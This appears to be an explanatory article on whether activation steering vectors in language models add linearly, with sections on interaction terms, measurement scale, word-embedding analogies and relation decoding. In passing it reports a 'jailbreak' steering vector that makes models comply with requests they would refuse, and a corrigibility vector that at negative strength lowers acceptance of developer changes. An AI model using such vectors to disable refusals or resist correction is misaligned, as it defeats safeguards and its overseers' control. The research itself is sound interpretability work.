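# Do language model behaviors combine linearly when activation vectors are added?

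## What would it mean for two behaviors to add?

Activation steering changes what a language model does while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher computes a vector (a list of numbers) for some property, such as a cheerful tone or answering in French, and adds it to the numbers the model holds partway through its computation. The output then often shifts toward that property. A researcher can also add the cheerfulness and French vectors together, hoping for cheerful French. Whether this works depends on the model and the vectors, and on what counts as working, because "the behaviors combine linearly" can mean several different things. Most of the experiments use open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, since the method needs access to a model's internals, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

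### From text to prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token has a number. For example, "cat" might be token 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The model uses this number to look up a vector, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta used in much of this research.

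The vector then passes through a series of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h below. Layer normalization rescales an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it.

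After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first logit minus the second. If the logits are equal, p is 50%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

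The model already works by adding vectors to a running sum, so adding another seems natural. But the later layers' response to two added vectors may not equal the sum of their responses to each vector alone.

### Where steering vectors come from

The usual recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. Take a set of texts that have the property and a set that lack it, run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

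v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

Averaging should cancel whatever the two sets share, such as topic or format, and leave the property. To build a vector for code safety, for instance, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, subtract the average over malicious prompts from the average over safe ones. Steering is then a single replacement during the forward pass (the computation that yields the next token):

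h becomes h + α × v

The number α is the strength. A negative strength pushes away from the property.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts and makes a vector by subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. Earlier researchers had searched for useful vectors by optimization. Adding the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" turned a hostile continuation of "I hate you because" into an affectionate one. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

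Turner and colleagues gave combining behaviors as a motivation for activation engineering. They imagined a model trained on writing by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Such a model would assign low probability to eloquent mathematical prose, since it had never seen any, and perhaps no prompt would elicit it. They suggested that activation engineering might activate the mechanisms for eloquence and mathematics at once, but they did not test this.

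A vector from one pair of prompts is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair had the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters. The effects varied across the seven behaviors they tested on Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, the one that accepts changes by the developers, rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at strength −1. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it.

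Researchers now apply the recipe widely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list refusal, hallucination and sycophancy among its targets. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviors and reports that the distance between the two averages has no meaningful relation to how well the vector steers. Others use steering as a causal test. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the vector is the average activation for prompts on which a model's answer derailed minus the average for the rest. Adding it at layer 40 while the model writes tests whether that direction changes the answers.

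### Four claims in one phrase

The first claim, about representation, is that when a model processes text that is both cheerful and French, its activation might equal a baseline plus a cheerfulness vector plus a French vector. Researchers can check this without steering the model. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, had models play fictional characters, scored each character on eight personality tendencies, and extracted vectors for single tendencies and pairs. For each pair, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and took the difference in mean activation between the top ten and the bottom ten. They then measured how much of this joint vector a weighted sum of the two single vectors could reproduce.

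After a least-squares fit of the two single vectors to the joint vector, scaled to length 1, the leftover part had an average length of 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 on Qwen3-8B and 0.19 on Gemma-3-4B. When the two single vectors came from an unrelated pair, the leftover lengths were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38. The leftover is perpendicular to the fitted part, so a length of 0.38 means the two single vectors account for about 86% of the joint vector's squared length. Gemma's lower figure is less impressive because all of its directions are more alike than the other models' directions. The fit also allowed any weights on the two vectors, which is a looser requirement than a plain sum. Zai and colleagues did not check whether the fitted sum steers the model as the joint vector does.

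Two vectors have an additive effect if, on some numerical measure of the model's output, the change from using both equals the sum of the changes from using each alone. *PERSONA* (2026) contains an example in which an "inventive" vector and a "nervous" vector are added, with carelessness as a side effect. The carelessness score was 2.8 without steering. The inventive vector alone raised it by 0.7 and the nervous vector alone by 7.7, so an additive effect would give a score of 11.2, which matches the score measured with both. This is one score for one pair of nearly perpendicular vectors, so it illustrates an additive effect but is weak evidence that effects add in general.

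People who want cheerful French usually want joint success, meaning coherent output in which both behaviors appear, whether or not the effects add exactly. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) measures this joint performance. It adds a vector for an output language to one for conciseness, or to a "jailbreak" vector that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and compares each pair with an explicit prompt asking for both behaviors. On average, language plus jailbreak beat the prompt on all four models, while language plus conciseness generally fell short of it.

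The most demanding claim is that a sum performs one task on the result of the other. This claim arises with function vectors, which are taken from prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and make a model carry out that task. Suppose vector u makes the model double a number and vector v makes it add one. Given 3, doubling first produces 7, while adding one first produces 8. But u + v is the same vector as v + u, so the order would have to come from somewhere else in the model or the prompt. A model that answered "6 and 4" would have done both tasks separately, which is joint success but not composition.

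In practice, one of these claims can hold while another fails. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, planted hints about a user's race, gender or age in conversations with five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then asked for five movie recommendations. They compared activations from conversations with two kinds of hint to those from conversations with one. The hints largely combined inside the models. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the best-fitting weighted sum of the one-hint vectors had average weights of 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 and 1. Across all the models and pairs, about 35% of the length of the two-hint vector remained unexplained, close to what Zai and colleagues found on Llama and Qwen using a quite different method.

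The recommendations were further from additive, shifting by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts. Some of that shortfall may come from measuring the shift as a distance between descriptions of the recommended movies. A distance is never negative, so incidental reshuffling of the list adds to each separate shift and is counted twice in the sum. Yan and colleagues caution that the internal and external numbers are in different units, and that the nonlinearity could lie in the unexplained part of the activation, in the later layers, or in both.

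Two vectors can often produce both behaviors in the same reply even when their effects don't add. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are one sentence long, a brevity vector alone raises this to 80%, and a French vector alone leaves it at 10%. With both vectors, 90% of replies are in French and 60% are one sentence long. If the effects on brevity added, 80% would be one sentence long, so the result is 20 points short. Still, at least half of all replies are both in French and one sentence long, and a user might be happy with that.

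Weak vectors are enough to produce the reverse case. Suppose one vector raises the log-odds of a French reply from −3 to −2, the other does the same for a one-sentence reply, and neither affects the other behavior's log-odds. For a yes-or-no outcome, the log-odds play the role of the logit gap x above. The effects add exactly, but with both vectors applied, each behavior appears in only 12% of replies, and if the two are independent, they appear together in about 1.4%.

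### The interaction term

Checking for an additive effect takes four runs of the model: with neither vector, with u, with v, and with both. Let f be the chosen measure of the output. Addition predicts the baseline plus two separate changes, f(h) + [f(h+u) − f(h)] + [f(h+v) − f(h)]. Subtract that prediction from the observed f(h+u+v) and the interaction term remains:

I(u,v) = f(h+u+v) − f(h+u) − f(h+v) + f(h)

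If the interaction term is zero, the effects add. If it is positive, the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects, and if it is negative, the combined effect is less. When f is smooth, the term reflects the curvature of f and usually shrinks faster than the separate effects as the added vectors get smaller.

Medical statisticians use the same quantity when a trial tests two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* writes it as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where the p's are the response rates with both treatments, only the first, only the second, and neither. Yan and colleagues use a version of it too. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of race-stereotyped movies by 0.26 when the conversation also hinted that the user was a woman, and by 0.10 when it hinted that the user was a man. The interaction was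 therefore about 0.17. Only 12 such contrasts across all the models remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

An interaction of zero is evidence of additivity only for the model states tested. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests additivity for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activations into many simpler parts. It reduces each behavior to a single number, typically a logit difference, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. It notes that a model can respond additively in the particular states an experiment visits and still be nonlinear elsewhere.

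The choice of f can determine whether two behaviors add. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens. The first token's logit starts at −3, the second's stays at 0, and each vector adds 2 to the first. The first token's logit is then −1 with either vector and 1 with both, so the effects on the logit add exactly. Its probability is 0.05 with no vector, 0.27 with either one, and 0.73 with both. Each vector alone raises the probability by 0.22, so addition predicts 0.49 for both together, but the actual value is 0.73. An experimenter would therefore report perfect additivity using the logits from these four runs, but strong synergy using the probabilities.

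Nor is the synergy a stable property of the two vectors. Move the starting point and it vanishes or changes sign:

| Starting logit | Neither vector | One vector | Both vectors | Addition predicts | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.49 | +0.24 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.19 | −0.24 |

In the last row addition predicts a probability above 1, which no vectors could achieve.

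In real measurements too, a combined effect can be smaller than the sum of its parts in one unit and larger in another. Panickssery and colleagues combined a steering vector with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for "myopic reward", a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The average probability of the myopic answer was 0.49 with neither, 0.66 with the vector, 0.81 with the prompt and 0.94 with both. Addition predicts 0.98, which is 0.04 more than observed. When the same four averages are converted to log-odds, addition predicts 2.15, which is 0.60 less than the observed 2.75. The conversion is rough, since the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds, and the comparison is also imperfect because a prompt is not a vector.

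Scores from questionnaires or from a second model acting as judge also have a maximum, which can hide addition. Before any steering, the Llama model that Zai and colleagues tested scored between 75 and 90 out of 100 on every tendency, and no single vector on any of their three models raised a score by more than 10.8 points. If two vectors each raise a score of 90 by 8 points, they cannot raise it by 16 together. The shortfall would look like interference between the behaviors, though the ceiling alone would explain it.

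The same problem arises in genetics. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found that genetic effects on height appear to depend on sex, with overwhelming statistical significance, when height is in centimeters, but not when it is on a logarithmic scale. Across 32 traits, taking logarithms removed 23% of the significant interactions with sex, and a wider family of rescalings removed 46%. No scale is neutral. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other in differences, in ratios, or in both. In the middle row of the table, differences in probability add, but each vector alone multiplies the probability by 4.2 and the pair multiplies it by 7.4, well short of 4.2 × 4.2.

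The sensible measure for steering depends on the purpose. Logits suit questions about mechanism because the network computes them directly, before softmax is applied. Someone deploying a steered model will care more about how often the behavior occurs. Costantino and colleagues show that one kind of interaction, a reversal of direction, remains under every rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. If a French vector makes French more likely on its own but less likely when the brevity vector is present, no such rescaling will make the two effects add.

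## What did word-embedding analogies show, and what did their critics find?

The hope that behaviors might combine linearly comes largely from an older result about single words. A word embedding gives each word one vector, usually with a few hundred entries, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, and no later layers process it. Embeddings therefore allow a simple test of the claim about representation, which is to check whether subtracting maleness from the vector for "king" and adding femaleness gives the vector for "queen".

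### King − man + woman

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the methods that became known as word2vec. In one of them, skip-gram, a small model predicts the words around a given word in a text, up to ten positions away. Training adjusts the word vectors to improve these predictions, using only running text and no dictionary or list of related words.

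In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied word vectors from an earlier kind of network. They found that each relation between words has a characteristic offset, meaning the difference between the two words' vectors. Adding the offset from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king" gives a vector very close to "queen". On a set of grammatical questions, this arithmetic gave the right word out of tens of thousands almost 40% of the time.

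For word2vec, Mikolov and colleagues wrote a larger test of 19,544 questions, now called the Google analogy test set. Skip-gram vectors with 640 entries correctly answered 55% of the semantic questions (such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?") and 59% of the grammatical ones. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Madrid − Spain + France is closest to Paris.

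An analogy question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", and the right answer is b*. The scoring rule computes a* − a + b, which I will call the landing point, and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that point.

The three input words a, a* and b are not eligible as answers. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

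Made-up vectors with two entries, one for royalty and one for femaleness, can illustrate the rule. The offset from "man" to "woman" is (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (0, 1), and adding it to "king", at (5, 1), gives (5, 2).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with landing point | Cosine with "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| queen | (5, 4) | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| throne | (6, 0) | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.92 | 0.83 |
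| woman | (1, 2) | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The word nearest to the result is "king", but the rule excludes it, so the answer is "queen". The offset did help, since without it the nearest eligible word to "king" would have been "throne". But the offset from "man" to "woman" is only a third as long as the one from "king" to "queen", so adding it to "king" gives a point still close to "king".

### How much of the score comes from the offset?

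Real embeddings behave much like this example. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested skip-gram vectors on the Google questions while allowing the input words as answers. The nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%, so the arithmetic almost never produced the right answer without excluding the input words.

This failure can be interpreted geometrically. If all word vectors have length 1, adding the borrowed offset to b gives a point closer to b* than to b only when the offset covers more than half the distance from b to b*, measured along the line between them. On this reading, most offsets fell short of halfway, though they could still have pointed in roughly the right direction. Analogy tests always add the offset at strength 1, but a researcher steering a language model can increase the strength.

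Accuracy collapsed less completely in a later test by Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019). In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, they used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when the input words were allowed as answers. The paper focuses mainly on analogies that researchers had cited as evidence of gender bias, such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The standard rule cannot return "computer programmer" here because it excludes input words. Without that exclusion, the answer was "computer programmer". Likewise, "man is to doctor as woman is to" gave "gynecologist" under the standard rule and "doctor" without the exclusion. Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings do contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to measure them.

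Excluding the three input words is reasonable when solving an analogy, and Linzen grants that a person would rule them out too. But the exclusion can make the score misleading as a measure of geometry, since the right word may win only because an input word that ranked higher was removed.

Linzen tested how often that happens by trying rules that leave out part of the arithmetic. On vectors trained with a window of five words on either side, the full rule scored 60%, adding a* to b without subtracting a scored 31%, and picking the nearest neighbor of b, with no offset, scored 24%. More than half of the full rule's score therefore depended on the offset, a better result for the method than one might expect from the 93% figure.

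Results varied widely around that average, though. For plurals, the nearest neighbor of b was correct 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the right word in 45% of cases. The vector for "bananas" is so close to the one for "banana" that the direction of a small offset hardly matters. Vectors trained with a two-word window scored lower overall, at 53%, but gave better evidence for consistent offsets because they beat the nearest-neighbor rule by 42 points instead of 36.

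A constant offset should also work equally well in both directions, but when Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell by 11 points on average. The drop from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states is understandable because a state has many cities. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and their countries, which match one to one. The nearest-neighbor rule tended to lose accuracy in the same categories, so part of the asymmetry comes from how crowded the space is around each word.

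*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found the same dependence on closeness in a broader test. Accuracy dropped as the answer got further from b, both for the offset rule and two alternatives that performed better. An embedding can't avoid this by placing all related words close together, because every word takes part in a great many relations.

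### Which relations have a consistent offset?

The choice of relations in the Google test set also inflates the method's scores. Two categories that pair capitals with countries make up 57% of the semantic questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced set called BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations and 99,200 questions in all. GloVe, an embedding method from Stanford University, scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS.

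Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors made by counting which words occur together and then compressing the counts. These averaged 22%, with much the same pattern of easy and hard relations:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student, students | 71% |
| Comparative | strong, stronger | 61% |
| Binary opposite | up, down | 33% |
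| Male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Exact synonym | sofa, couch | 16% |
| Verb and "-able" form | allow, allowable | 4% |
| Animal and shelter | fox, den | 0% |

Analogies based on the male-female relation, the one behind the famous example, worked only a quarter of the time. Grammatical regularity doesn't guarantee success either. The "-able" ending is about as regular as the plural, but it changes the part of speech, and "allowable" appears in quite different contexts from "allow".

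A low score could mean that the answer is too far away or that the offsets disagree with one another. To distinguish these explanations, Rogers and colleagues kept the target word the same and varied the example pair. They asked for the word that relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire", then repeated the question with nine other pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only "apply" and "reapply" produced "remarry". The other nine pairs produced "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". Since the distance from "marry" to "remarry" never changed, the offsets must have differed. However, "remarry" lost by small margins, in several cases 0.02 or less in cosine similarity.

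If each offset is a shared direction plus noise, averaging over several pairs should help. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) found that simple averaging beat the best existing methods. Panickssery and colleagues averaged steering vectors over hundreds of prompt pairs for the same reason. By also estimating whether a candidate belongs to the right class of words, Drozd and colleagues improved accuracy further, by up to 30% for some embeddings and relations. The embeddings therefore held information about these relations that a single offset could not recover.

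Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared word-embedding offsets with human judgments of how similar two relations are. The offsets matched those judgments better for some semantic relations than for others. Chen and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to constraints that hold in any vector space, so better training would not remove them.

### Why are there offsets at all?

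Neural training turns out not to be essential. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, compared word2vec with plain count vectors, in which each entry stands for one context, such as "the next word is majesty". The entry holds the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word w and the context c, with negative values replaced by zero:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(c | w) / P(c)]

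If "throne" is 20 times as likely near "queen" as it is in general, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is log 20. With the usual scoring rule, the count vectors got 45% of the Google analogy questions right and word2vec got 63%.

Much of that gap came from the scoring. For vectors of length 1, choosing the word nearest the landing point is equivalent to choosing the word x with the highest value of

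cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

One large term can outweigh the other two. For the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the count vectors produced "Mosul", an Iraqi city. Mosul scored 0.244 − 0.031 + 0.031 = 0.244, and Iraq scored 0.206 − 0.038 + 0.049 = 0.217. Iraq was more similar to England, as a country should be, but Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad outweighed this.

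Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying the similarities to b and a* and dividing by the similarity to a, with 0.001 added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Iraq then scores higher, 0.259 to 0.236. Under this rule the count vectors scored 68% and word2vec 67%, which suggests that word2vec preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence counts. The multiplicative rule doesn't compute a point in the vector space, so its success shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that plain addition retrieves it.

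Other work by Levy and Goldberg in 2014 tied word2vec directly to PMI, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts. Training word2vec roughly amounts to factorizing a table of PMI values, that is, finding short vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. Suppose the match were exact. Then if queen − king = woman − man, every context c would satisfy

P(c | queen) / P(c | king) = P(c | woman) / P(c | man)

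For the analogy to hold exactly, if "she" is five times as likely near "woman" as near "man", it must also be five times as likely near "queen" as near "king", and the two ratios must match for every other context too. Real text can satisfy this condition only approximately. Theories of word analogies differ in what they assume about language, or about the vectors, to make the condition plausible.

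Arora and colleagues offered a geometric explanation of the analogies in 2016, which assumes that word vectors point uniformly in all directions. Later theories tried to avoid this strong assumption about the whole vocabulary.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) derives analogies from paraphrases, where a single word has the same neighbors as a pair of words together. Suppose "royal" and "woman" occur independently of each other, both in general and near any given context word. If "crown" is 20 times as likely as usual near "royal" and 1.5 times as likely near "woman", then it is 30 times as likely near both. The logarithms of these ratios, called PMI values, therefore add, and the vector of a word that paraphrases the pair is the sum of the pair's vectors. The king–queen analogy follows if "king" and "woman" together have the same neighbors as "queen" and "man" together. The proof includes explicit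 error terms for imperfect paraphrases and for words that are not independent. It can therefore cover any relation, but it predicts a good analogy only where those errors are small or cancel.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions for a relation to have a constant offset in skip-gram and GloVe vectors. It measures the association between two words x and y by PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), where p(x, y) is the probability that they occur together. This number must be the same for every pair in the relation, so "king" and "queen" must be as strongly associated as "man" and "woman". The association between "king" and "man" must also equal that between "queen" and "woman", and the four word vectors must lie in one plane, which four points rarely do in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

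The theorem also treats an analogy as a shift that can be undone, so many-to-one relations cannot have an exact offset. Adding the same vector to "Sacramento" and "Stockton" can give exactly "California" both times only if the two cities have identical vectors. This fits Linzen's poor results when he reversed the city-and-state questions.

A more recent theory starts from the attributes of words. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, model each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal, which determine how often words occur together. Relations that switch one attribute and leave the rest alone then produce parallel offsets. The model accounts for four earlier observations:

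- Analogies already appear in the few strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) of the co-occurrence table.
- They improve and then level off as the embedding includes more of these patterns.
- They work better when the table holds logarithms of the co-occurrence ratios instead of the ratios themselves.
- They survive when researchers remove from the corpus every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen".

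The last observation is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on how often "king" and "queen" appear together. It suggests that the offset comes from how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary. The attribute model fits gender and number naturally, but it applies less obviously to a fox and its den, because no single attribute separates the two words.

Also in 2025, Karkada and colleagues derived equations for how the vectors in word2vec-like models develop during training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* extends this kind of analysis toward language models and finds that concepts emerge as principal components, the main directions of variation, in the statistics of the training text. These theories give a reason to expect linear structure in what a network learns from text, but they use models far simpler than a working language model. They also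 do not establish what later layers do with a sum of vectors.

### Adding words to make phrases

Steering with two vectors resembles another, older use of word vectors, in which researchers add the vectors for two words to represent a phrase. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared adding the vectors with multiplying them entry by entry. In their example, each entry counts how often a word occurs near "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" or "jokey" (their spelling of jockey). "Horse" is (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and "run" is (1, 8, 4, 4, 0), so the sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) and the product is (0, 48, 8, 40, 0). The sum is nonzero wherever either word's entry is, while the product is nonzero only where both are. Kartsaklis (2014), in *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras*, likens the sum to a union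 of features and the product to an intersection.

Mitchell and Lapata chose verbs whose meaning depends on the subject, such as "glow", which is close to "burn" for a fire but to "beam" for a face. They had 49 people rate the similarity of sentences such as "the fire glowed" and "the fire burned", then checked whether the combined vectors gave similar ratings. Adding the vectors did not separate good matches from bad ones, as the average cosine was 0.59 for both. The correlation with human ratings was 0.04 for added vectors, 0.08 when the subject was ignored, and 0.17 for multiplied vectors. The task was hard for people too, as their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.40.

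Whether this result counts against addition depends on the units, as it did for logits and probabilities. The vector entries were ratios, P(c | w) / P(c), and multiplying two ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, which are PMI values. The winning product was therefore a sum in roughly the units that word2vec uses. But the experiment compared sentences on the ratio scale, so the result does not prove that adding word2vec vectors would have done well. It does count against adding raw ratios, which agrees with the finding that analogies work better on logarithms.

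Changing units cannot fix the problem of word order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same product as well as the same sum. Giving subjects and verbs different weights helps a little, and Mitchell and Lapata got a correlation of 0.09 with 80% of the weight on the verb. But a weighted sum still doesn't let one word act on another, which is the same obstacle that "double it, then add one" poses for steering. Idioms are another exception, as *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* acknowledges, since the meaning of "hot dog" is not a combination of heat and dogs. Still, Kartsaklis describes sums and products as baselines that are hard to beat with more sophisticated methods on many practical tasks.

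### Controls for a test of addition

Linzen recommended that anyone reporting analogy scores also report the score for the nearest neighbor of b, and perhaps the score without subtracting a. Steering tests need similar baselines. If a French vector alone already makes most replies short, short French replies after adding both a French and a brevity vector are little evidence that the two effects combine. A fair test reports results for each vector alone as well as the pair, and replaces one of the two with a random vector of the same length to see whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. Reversing one vector is also a useful check, because the reversed offset often still found the right plural in the analogy tests.

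In the analogy test, the arithmetic usually returned the word it started from, and the scoring rule hid this. A similar problem arises in steering when the model gives a reply it would have given with no vector, or with only one. Discarding such replies before computing a success rate will overstate how well addition works, so the rate should include them as failures.

Results should also be reported separately for each kind of pair. Language and tone may combine well because a reply can easily have both, while two tones may require conflicting word choices. An average over many language-and-tone pairs would therefore be a poor guide to how two tones combine, just as results on the Google set's thousands of questions about capitals were a poor guide to results on animal-and-shelter pairs such as fox and den.

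## Does concept arithmetic work inside a language model?

Steering adds vectors to activations. Unlike word embeddings, activations depend on the preceding words and change from layer to layer. Some words are also split into several tokens. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, gives the example of "patrolling", which is split into "pat" and "rolling". Models tend to assemble the meaning of such a word at its last token, so researchers usually treat the activation there as the word's vector.

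One activation also mixes several kinds of information. The activation for "boat" can reflect the word's meaning, its sound, its first letter and that it is singular. It must also help the model predict the next token. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They could recover an athlete's sport from the activation for the athlete's name at layers 7 to 17. In later layers their method failed, except when the sport came immediately after the name. They suggest that late layers replace facts about the current word with information about the next one.

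Researchers can look for concept arithmetic in two ways. They can copy activations out of the model and do arithmetic on them, as with word embeddings, or they can add a vector during a forward pass and check whether the output changes as predicted. Only the second method tests how later layers respond to the sum, which is what steering depends on.

### A vector that turns countries into capitals

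In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that some models add an offset by themselves. They prompted models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters with a worked example, such as a country and its capital, followed by a new country. After each layer, they decoded the residual stream at the last token into a word, as if that layer were the final one. For Poland, the top word was at first "Poland" and later changed to "Warsaw" when a feed-forward layer added its update.

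That update might contain the word "Warsaw", or it might move any country toward its capital. Merullo and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in GPT-2 Medium, a small model. Its later feed-forward layers produce a vector that works as a "get the capital" function, and adding this vector to the activation for Poland makes the model output "Warsaw".

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the same decoding method to two-step tasks. They could decode the English opposite from the middle layers when Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, but not the director's name when it gave the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, the better a constant offset between the model's input and output vectors fitted the whole task, the weaker the signal of the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.65). A constant offset that fits a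 two-step task well is therefore not evidence that the model adds a separate offset for each step.

### Relations that need a matrix

Hernandez and colleagues tested a looser kind of linearity. Let s be the activation for a subject, such as Miles Davis, at a middle layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer, "trumpet". They asked whether the computation in between is close to an affine map, meaning a matrix plus an offset:

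o ≈ W s + b

They computed W by measuring how small changes in s change o in the model and averaging over eight examples. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often it gave the same first token as the model.

In 48% of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, the map matched the model for most subjects. It matched 84% to 87% of capital cities, depending on the wording of the prompt, but only 41% to 46% of people's occupations. No linear method matched more than 6% of company chief executives, although GPT-J named dozens of them correctly. An offset alone did clearly worse than the full map. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) later found that affine maps could recover facts in five language models, more easily for people than for films.

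A successful affine map is weaker evidence for concept arithmetic than a constant offset. Suppose a musician's vector has one entry for fame and one for instrument, with 1 standing for the trumpet. Miles Davis is (5, 1), an unknown trumpeter is (2, 1), and the word "trumpet" is (0, 1). Getting to "trumpet" takes an offset of (−5, 0) from Davis and (−2, 0) from the unknown trumpeter, so no single offset works for both, but a matrix that sets the first entry to zero does. Matrices can express far more than offsets because they have more parameters. For GPT-J's 4,096-entry activations, a matrix has nearly 17 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for an offset.

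The difference also matters for combining relations. Applying one affine map after another gives W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂, which generally depends on the order of the maps, unlike a sum of two offsets.

If the map from the subject vector s to o were exactly affine (o = Ws + b), adding u and v to s would change o by Wu + Wv, so their effects would add with no interaction. GPT-J only approximates this. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues compared the actual change in o between two subjects with the change predicted from the average slope. The actual change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the predicted change, whereas an affine map would give a ratio of 1.

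Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested the matrix and the offset separately on relations from BATS. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone matched 90% of GPT-J's answers, and the two together matched 95%. An offset alone could not reproduce these relations, even though regular plurals were among the easiest for word-embedding offsets. The offset mattered more on the remaining relations, where the matrix alone matched 40% of answers and the two together matched 61%. For things and their colors in Llama-7B, the matrix alone scored 19%, an offset alone 45%, and the two together 70%.

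The failure on plurals does not rule out a plural offset within a single layer. Xia and Kalita's maps start at layers 3 to 9 and end at the last layer, so the matrix may mainly convert one layer's encoding into another's.

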